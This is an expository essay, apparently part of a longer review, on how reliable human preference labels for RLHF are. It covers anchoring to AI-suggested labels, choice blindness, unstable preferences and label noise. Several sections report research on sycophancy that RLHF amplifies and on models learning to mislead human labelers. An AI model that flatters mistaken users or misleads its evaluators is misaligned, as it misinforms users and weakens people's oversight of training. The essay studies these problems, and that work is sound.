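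*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how the features of a response related to the ratings people gave it. Length, which the survey of people's priorities didn't cover, had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt.

These associations don't show that length misled anyone, because longer answers often contain more of what a person wants. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users choose between two anonymous answers, notes that an earlier project had adjusted a public ranking of models for length and formatting. The adjustment changed the ranking but couldn't show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The experiment with the lawyers is better evidence because the researchers changed the lengths themselves, though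 they couldn't completely separate length from quality.

Confidence is more clearly a problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of labelers mark specific errors in responses and another rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single rating could easily hide them.

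The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the labelers'. The labelers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. The labelers also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

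These labelers came from an online platform and judged models that are now several generations old. The 2026 ratings differ slightly on tone. Cautious wording made almost no difference to them, though refusals and disclaimers lowered them by about 2 points. Both results could be true, because the 2026 study measured what people liked, while Hosking and colleagues measured whether people noticed errors.

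Labelers may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data in terms of 23 features, then tested which features predicted the labelers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

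In October 2026, however, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta pointed out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with users is often correct, since users are often right. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user in the Anthropic data and two newer datasets. In all three, the most common result was a tie between the preferred response and its rival.

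| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Share of untied pairs won by the more agreeable response | Difference when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% | −2.3 points |

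The last column shows the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. This column matters most because agreement in these cases is usually a mistake. The datasets differ widely on it. Chatbot Arena's voters were often judging answers to their own questions, so the agreeable response flattered them. Anthropic's labelers judged as though they had written the requests, and the people in Community Alignment took part in a project about differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what the task asks of them. Their results don't support the explanation that human feedback makes models flatter people because labelers generally like agreement.

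### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. With the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, ideal RLHF training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a behavior becomes more common exactly when responses with that behavior have a higher average multiplier than those without it.

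Suppose the reward model gives a response $b$ extra points for agreeing with a mistaken user, and that the responses otherwise score alike. If the model agrees with such users a fraction $q$ of the time before training and $q'$ afterwards, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

The weakest preference in the table, 52.5%, corresponds to a bonus of 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, this bonus multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time would end up agreeing with them 65% of the time.

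Real training rarely reaches the ideal result, and the 52.5% figure comes from all kinds of claims, including many on which the user was right. If labelers also prefer accurate responses, corrections earn points too, which could cancel the bonus for agreement. The result also depends on the starting point, since a model that initially agreed with mistaken users only 0.1% of the time would reach 0.7%. But the example shows why a developer can't dismiss a bias just because it is small in the labels. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried.

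In 2023, Sharma and colleagues trained a model against Claude 2's reward model, which used both human and AI judgments. Some forms of sycophancy increased during training and others decreased. They also told a model to agree with users, then picked the best of 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 25% of the chosen responses still agreed with the misconception when the judge always preferred the truth, compared with about 75% when the judge was Claude 2's reward model.

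The chance that a labeler picks the better response, $p$ in the selection formula, can also fall during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can raise labelers' error rates without improving the answers. If $p$ falls from one round to the next, a developer who measured it only at the start would overestimate the gain from every later round.

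## Do labelers follow an AI's suggestion when they see one?

A labeler's accuracy also depends on what they see before deciding. Many labeling tools now show a model's label and ask a person to confirm or correct it, which is called pre-annotation. This seems faster than labeling from scratch, but the suggestion may sway the labeler's judgment, or the labeler may barely check it.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment toward a value or answer seen beforehand. In a demonstration that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so any movement toward its number was a mistake. But a model's suggestion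 is usually right more often than chance, so it is sensible for labelers to move toward it some of the time.

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's proposal without examining it enough to catch its errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) attributes it to anchoring and time pressure, but anchoring and rubber-stamping can occur separately. If a tool has marked the friendly warfarin answer as safe, an anchored labeler reads the answer and has some doubt about the ibuprofen, but dismisses it as minor because of the tool's mark. A labeler who rubber-stamps clicks "confirm" without reading as far as the ibuprofen.

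Labelers who check an item but miss the error give the same label as labelers who accept the AI's suggestion without checking, so error rates alone can't distinguish the two. If labelers miss 40% of a model's errors, they may be checking every item and catching 60% of the errors, or skipping a quarter of the items and catching 80% of the errors in the rest. Making them slow down should help in the second case but might do little in the first.

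### Suggestions on a task with several defensible answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far suggestions move labels when there is no single right answer. Crowdworkers chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine, applied to each of 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about Covid-19. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some labelers worked unaided. Others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted in the form. Including repeats with Llama 3.1 70B and with a set of conversations from Boston, the experiment had 410 labelers and over 7,000 annotations.

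| How many of the five labelers had to choose a theme | Share of GPT-4's themes that unaided labelers chose | Share that labelers chose after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Labelers still adopted the themes when told they came from AI. Unanimous agreement was most common when the form had highlighted the themes in advance.

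The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided labelers spent 54 seconds per quote, while those who saw GPT-4's themes spent 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Labelers who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to simple check questions were wrong, with or without help, and the difference wasn't significant. These results look more like anchoring than accepting suggestions without thought, though a labeler could pass the easy check questions and still accept a doubtful theme.

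The effect matters most when a team uses the checked labels to measure the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. The unaided majority found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while labelers who saw GPT-4's themes found 19.

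None of this proves that the labels got worse, since the suggestions may have reminded labelers of themes they would otherwise have overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports some evidence that people miss labels that apply. Labelers marked speakers' attributes, such as gender, in a large collection of texts, and an expert later settled cases where their labels differed from a language model's. For eight of the nine attributes, over 90% of the labels people had applied were correct, but people had often found only about half of the cases where an attribute applied. They probably missed less in the texts where they and the model agreed, but reminders could still be useful when the list of options is long.

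In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), labelers who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with the model's labels and so with one another. That would happen whether the model was right or wrong, so higher agreement among labelers doesn't show that their labels are more accurate.

### Who lets wrong suggestions through

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could decide which ones would be wrong and how.

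Labelers were scored on the last seven of ten tables. Four of those seven had a wrong figure and three had a right one. Accuracy was 66% to 68%, compared with the 57% someone would have scored by rejecting every figure without looking.

Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,200 of the labelers had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favorable views accepted more wrong figures. Skeptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Labelers who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as those with favorable views, so an ordinary group of labelers may tend to trust AI.

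The skeptics' advantage depends partly on how often the suggestions are wrong, and here more than half were. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and accepts 80% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 55% and accepts 90%. When four in seven suggestions are wrong, the skeptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 70%. When only one in twenty is wrong, the skeptic is right about 80% of the time and the enthusiast 88%. A project with an accurate model could therefore get less accurate labels by hiring skeptics, though they would still catch more of the model's errors.

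Two changes that might seem likely to affect how closely people check had no clear effect:

- **Bonus pay.** The researchers offered half of the labelers an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. These labelers were no more accurate. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the labelers may already have been doing their best.
- **Early impressions.** Half of the labelers saw three wrong figures at the start, and the other half saw three right ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the later tables. They may have judged each figure afresh, or they may have arrived with views about AI that three screens couldn't change. Anyone who missed the early errors also had no reason to become more suspicious.

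The result on early impressions is about trust in the AI, so it doesn't show that labelers resisted anchoring to the suggested figure. Every labeler saw a suggestion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

A third change did affect behavior. Half of the labelers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures. Beck and colleagues stress that the extra work led these labelers to miss more errors. But they also made fewer needless corrections, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. There was no difference in accuracy in a regression that controlled for the labelers' characteristics.

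The errors that labelers missed suggest that rubber-stamping wasn't the main problem. Labelers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Someone who approves everything would miss the misspelled figures too, so if rubber-stamping was equally common on all the tables, it could explain at most 18% of the answers. Labelers missed 69% of the rule-based errors, and most of those misses must then have come from people who looked but didn't know enough. The warfarin error also took knowledge of the subject to catch.

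This is a reason for caution when a report says that a person checked a model's labels and approved nearly all of them. In *DOCKET* (2026), which concerns public comments on proposed US regulations, one of the researchers looked at the model's labels together with the texts and upheld 97 of 102. The researchers say the check wasn't blind. If the checker had caught errors only as often as Beck and colleagues' labelers caught the rule-based ones, the five corrections would imply about 16 errors in total. The true number is probably lower, because the checker knew the project well and the disagreements were borderline cases, but we can't determine it from the approval rate alone.

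### Fair tests against unaided labeling

Older research on grammar annotation has better controls. Linguists build training data for parsers, which are programs that analyze sentence structure, by marking which word each word depends on and how. They have long saved time by correcting a parser's output instead of starting from scratch.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether people follow a program's suggestions, using five trained students at MIT and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote a syntactic analysis from scratch and another corrected it, while two more each corrected the output of a different parser. Every version therefore got one human review, and the reviewers didn't know whether they were correcting a person or a program. The fifth student then ranked the versions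 wherever they differed, without knowing where they came from.

These judges preferred the version that a person had started. When two versions disagreed about which word another word depended on, the judges chose the person's version over the versions based on the two parsers 64% and 61% of the time. In the comparison with the first parser, the versions disagreed on 444 of 6,979 words, so the judges preferred the person's version on a net 124 words, or about 1.8 in every 100. The effect was small but real, and rubber-stamping is an unlikely explanation because reviewers had to remove a mark beside each word to approve its analysis. Starting from a parser's output also inflated that parser's measured accuracy. The first parser matched 82% of the analysis that people had written and corrected, but 89% of the version that began as its own output.

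*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable result with Czech sentences. Four labelers each corrected a parser's output on some texts and worked from scratch on others, and nobody saw the same text twice. Without any other aids, accuracy was 95.0% when they started from the parser's output and 94.5% when they worked from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. Across all conditions, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Agreement between labelers was also slightly higher with the parser, which the researchers attribute partly to its influence on them.

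The quality of the parser may explain much of the difference. The Czech parser had scored about 91% on similar text before the project changed some of its rules, while the parsers at MIT scored about 82% on the learners' essays. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, on marking personal details in pathology reports, also found that suggestions saved time and made little difference to quality. Its researchers warn that a weaker tool could lower quality.

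Checking a chatbot's facts is closer to what labelers do for post-training. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind had crowdworkers judge whether 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. Working alone, the labelers were right 75.1% of the time on average. An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The labelers' majority vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences.

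The team then showed labelers different amounts of the AI's work. When labelers saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too much, and when the AI was wrong, they did worse than labelers without help. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and gave the other sentences to labelers who saw the evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, better than either the AI or the labelers alone. But the benefit faded as labelers gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

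*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found that, when checking facts, people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation accepted more of an AI's answers than people who had only the source document, while those who saw retrieved passages accepted fewer. Evidence can therefore also make people too suspicious.

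A simple model shows why an AI's verdict can improve or damage labels. In the model, each labeler adopts the verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the accuracy rates from Jain and colleagues.

| Sentences | Labeler alone | AI alone | Labeler who adopts the verdict half the time | How often two labelers agree, alone | How often they agree, with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
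| All | 75.1% | 87.7% | 81.4% | 63% | 75% |
| Those where the AI was least confident | 71.3% | 60.5% | 65.9% | 59% | 67% |

Agreement rises in both rows, but accuracy falls in the second. A project that judged its labels by agreement alone would count both changes as improvements. The risk is greatest on questions that are hard for the AI, which is also where developers most need human labelers.

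### What carries over to comparisons

In these experiments, people moved toward a proposed label. None of the experiments involved choosing between two responses, and an ordinary comparison doesn't suggest which response is better. How far the result applies to preference data depends on what else the labeler sees.

An interface that selects a default choice or displays an AI's verdict, such as "Response B is better", most closely resembles the highlighted themes in Schroeder and colleagues' form, so labelers would probably follow it often. A labeler who adopts the verdict adds no judgment of their own, so the developer pays for a human label that only copies the AI's.

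Some current tools try to limit this. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a language model's suggested labels but makes them select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This makes it a little harder to accept a suggestion without thinking, but seeing the suggestion can still anchor reviewers. Reviewers in the MIT experiment also had to act on every word, and the results still showed anchoring.

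Demonstrations can have the same problem if labelers edit a model's draft instead of writing from scratch. The grammar studies are fairly direct evidence of this, because correcting a parser's output is a form of editing, though nobody in them edited prose. Supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of the final answer, including those the labeler didn't change. If the draft contains advice to the warfarin patient that an occasional dose is fine, and the labeler only improves the tone, the bad advice enters the training data as a human demonstration. The model would also score too high on a test set that labelers made by editing its drafts, as the parsers did.

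An ordinary comparison has no suggested label, so only the answers themselves could anchor the labeler. A labeler who has never thought about the warfarin question may form an idea of a good answer from the two on the screen. If both are three paragraphs long and neither lists the signs of bleeding, the labeler may assume that length is normal and not notice that the list is missing. Someone who had first sketched their own answer would be more likely to notice. This is plausible, but it is an inference from experiments on suggested labels, none of which measured it.

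Even if an AI's suggestion sways labelers, the damage may be limited, because a labeler can rank two answers correctly with a poor idea of the ideal one. If labelers judged the second answer by the standard of the first, showing the pair in random order would keep this from favoring either answer on average, though the effect would still add noise. Random order doesn't help when both answers have the same fault.

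### When both answers are wrong

Suppose a model's responses are wrong 40% of the time. Both responses in a pair will be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) if the errors are independent, and 40% of the time if the two responses always succeed or fail together.

Real models should fall between these extremes, because some prompts are harder than others. If $e$ is the chance of a wrong response to a particular prompt, and the model writes two responses separately, then across all prompts

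$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \operatorname{mean}(e^2) = \operatorname{mean}(e)^2 + \operatorname{variance}(e)$$

The more the errors concentrate on particular prompts, the more the error rate varies across prompts and the more often both answers are wrong. For example, a model that is wrong 40% of the time on average might be wrong 10% of the time on half the prompts and 70% on the other half.

| How errors are spread | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Chosen answer wrong, perfect labeler | Chosen answer wrong, labeler who picks the right one 75% of the time |
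|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 48% | 16% | 16% | 28% |
| Half the prompts easy, half hard | 45% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Always the same for both answers | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A label can reflect correctness only when exactly one answer in the pair is right. This is true of nearly half the pairs in the top row and none in the bottom row, where even a perfect labeler picks a wrong answer as often as the model writes one. If both answers are right, the choice can reflect only qualities such as tone or completeness, which does no harm. If both are wrong, training raises the score of the more appealing wrong answer.

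Showing more responses helps only if the errors differ. All four responses would be wrong for 2.6% of prompts if errors were independent, 12% in the mixed case and 40% if errors always coincided. So ranking four to nine responses, as InstructGPT's labelers did, protects much less on prompts where the model reliably makes the same mistake.

An error that appears in both answers may also be harder to notice. The two warfarin answers contradict each other about ibuprofen, so even a labeler who knows nothing about blood thinners has a reason to look it up. If both had approved the drug, nothing would prompt a check, and the labeler might take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

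The research on suggestions offers only indirect evidence about how often models share errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (an F1 score of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people. Different models can therefore interpret a task in a way that people don't, though on a subjective task this isn't necessarily an error. In Berzak and colleagues' study, when a reviewer approved an analysis that only one parser had produced, judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had produced it, judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time, so agreement between the parsers was a fairly good sign that they were right. But two responses in a comparison often come from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two programs with different designs.

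A form with a "both wrong" option would at least record the problem. The ordinary reward model loss can't use that answer, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. The developer would have to drop the pair, or collect a separate judgment of whether each response is correct and train on that too. The option also has to be easy to use, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that labelers would choose it less often if they then had to write a correction.

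## Is a recorded preference stable enough to train on?

Training on comparisons assumes that each click reflects a preference the labeler holds, with some random error. If so, the same person should usually make the same choice a few days later or when the answers appear in the other order, and should recognize the choice as their own.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

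In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on the kind of comparison that trains chatbots. (Wenbin Wu is at Cambridge Judge Business School and is not the Wu who led OpenAI's project on book summaries.) Fifty workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, each judged 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the worker only one of the two responses on a new screen, labeled it as the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the response the worker had rejected.

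Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. The 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% treats the 200 trials as independent, but the 18 reports came from 11 people, so the interval should be somewhat wider. Nine more people described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, although they hadn't reported any swaps when they happened.

| What the written reason showed | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
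| The worker said this wasn't the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| The reason fitted the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reason fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| The reason was too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row is the clearest case of choice blindness. One worker chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, which linked the devil to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the rejected answer instead, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate. Only about a fifth of the swaps produced reasons like this. Workers in the second row may have written from memory and barely looked at the screen, which is careless but doesn't mean they had no preference. The line between these categories is approximate because language models did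 the first sorting and Wu checked it by hand.

### What the swaps mean for training data

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary labels are reversed, because a normal labeling tool stores the original click and a swap on a later screen wouldn't change it. Wu argues that people who notice a swap without objecting produce the same corrupted signal as people who don't notice, but this is true only if the swapped response replaces the original choice in the data.

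The workers may also have had unusually weak preferences. They matched the dataset's original labels 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, and the responses came from models that are several generations old. Professional labeling tools often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

The study is much stronger evidence that a written reason doesn't prove the labeler thought about the choice. Workers who had just seen a swap wrote reasons as long as their other ones and spent about as much time on them, so a manager who read only the reasons would have trouble telling which ones followed a swap.

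Some projects collect reasons with every label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released an NVIDIA dataset in which labelers explained each preference. A model trained to write out the reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1 on a test of reward models, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Poor reasons may explain the lower score, but writing a whole explanation is also harder to learn than giving a single verdict.

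Choice blindness could also make software errors harder to catch. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which response counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found it only when they inspected the data months after its release. If a similar bug reversed labelers' choices, they might not notice even when shown their stored answers.

### Asking the same person twice

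Survey researchers have worried about unstable answers for much longer. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions again, their answers often had little relation to their earlier ones. An answer from someone with no real opinion on the question is called a non-attitude.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the data for RLHF may contain non-attitudes. They suggest four checks, which are repeating a question later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, and testing whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. These checks can't detect labelers who consistently read the instructions in different ways. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

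Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgments people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

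These numbers cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also used the type of content to classify each case, which helps explain why every inconsistency about greetings and thanks was classified as a non-attitude. The inconsistencies were also in scores rather than comparisons, and someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose a polite greeting over a rude one every time.

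A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to ordinary comparisons. People compared two responses, from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". Random choice could easily produce the second result, and the sample is too small to be sure that the two groups differ.

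Suppose each choice departs from a person's usual preference with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two choices by the same person then match with probability

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

A rate of 68% implies that $e$ is about 20%. Two labelers with identical tastes who each departed from those tastes 20% of the time would also agree on only 68% of pairs, and agreement between labelers in the main datasets runs from about 62% to 77%. Much of the disagreement between labelers could therefore come from each labeler's own inconsistency. That explanation is less likely when at least one labeler has a strong preference, as in the 24% of examples from NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 data that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted as divided.

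Other evidence suggests steadier choices. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers in reverse order. The verdicts matched more than 90% of the time. Each verdict was the majority vote of three labelers, which makes verdicts steadier but probably explains only part of the difference. If single labelers matched their earlier choices 68% of the time, majorities of three people with the same tastes would match about 81% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably also easy, because the models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o.

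### Wording and display order

Ghafouri and colleagues checked the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
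| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same share of inconsistent people. For the app, people moved in both directions, so the average barely changed. For the reactor, the average fell by about 15 points, and asking more people would only have measured the effect of the wording more precisely. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find the first reactor prompt worse because it mentions ignoring alarms.

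The question that labelers answer can also affect their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives by a simulated car. People could prefer the drive that earned more points or the one with better decisions, which weren't always the same. Changing only the question moved their choices toward the intended standard in some settings but not others. The researchers expect the difference between the two standards to matter less for single chatbot answers.

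They also describe earlier studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Such a label may be stable and carefully considered, but it records what the labeler wants the model to learn rather than which answer they would prefer to receive.

The order of the answers seems to have a smaller effect on people. In Wang and colleagues' data, labelers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favored the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time in another dataset, where the responses were in random order.

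Language models that replace labelers have more trouble with order. On average, the twelve model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the responses changed places. Wu also tested fifteen models for choice blindness by telling each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was there, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only a label. When the researcher said that the other response was much better, the models typically switched about 91% of the time.

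### Flipping labels on purpose

To find out how much unstable labels matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on the pairs, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu then evaluated both models on 8,552 held-out pairs with unchanged labels.

The reward signal in this experiment is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma 2. Accuracy on the held-out pairs fell much more slowly. The figures for DeBERTa were:

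| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy | Held-out pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its preference on about one pair in nine. About 6.1% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of these changes, though some of them are probably ordinary variation between training runs.

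The held-out labels also contain errors, which hide some of the damage. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in Anthropic's data were already wrong, but the 63% agreement behind that estimate would imply about 25% if all pairs were equally hard. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, each point of accuracy the model loses shows up as only half a point.

The halved signal is less serious than it sounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, randomly reversing about 19% of labels should halve the score gap for a pair on which 90% of labelers agree, and reversing about 25% should halve it for a pair that splits 60 to 40. The two results fall on either side of this range, so some shrinkage is expected. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could get the same result from RLHF by halving the penalty strength $\beta$. Pairs that the reward model now ranks the wrong way round are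 harder to correct.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing labels on the pairs with the widest score gaps changed DeBERTa's preference on 23% of held-out pairs, about the same as random reversals. Reversing labels on the pairs with the narrowest gaps changed it on 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random, and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. The repeat test gave weak evidence that people's choices are least stable on close pairs. If so, real errors may do more damage than an equal number of random ones.

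This result needs repeating on other data because the Bradley-Terry loss suggests the opposite. Its gradient is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Wu argues that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns, but didn't test this separately. "Close" here refers to the reward model's scores, so two answers that differ greatly in quality can count as close if the model hasn't learned which facts matter. This might be true of the warfarin answers.

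In a final test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on the original labels judged the picks. Choosing from more responses helped less as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% it didn't help at all. Every reward model, including the one trained on labels that were half wrong, still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the selection was working. No people judged the picks, and the experiment didn't include any reinforcement learning.

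### When errors average out

A common reply to all of this is that random errors average out over a large dataset. Suppose a fraction $p$ of labelers would prefer response A, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels then gets reversed at random. The share of labels that favor A becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the labels still favor the same response on average. The difference from 50% is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong, 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

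Experiments with random errors fit this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, but larger reward models still improved much as they had with clean labels. The researchers suspect that the pattern needs more comparisons to appear clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model remained competitive when 25% of its labels were randomly corrupted, but learned essentially nothing when all of them were random.

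By this calculation, true non-attitudes are among the less harmful errors. If labelers choose at random on 20% of comparisons, half of those labels are wrong, so 10% of all labels are reversed. But people with no opinion may instead judge by an answer's length or confident tone, which would bias the labels in a consistent direction.

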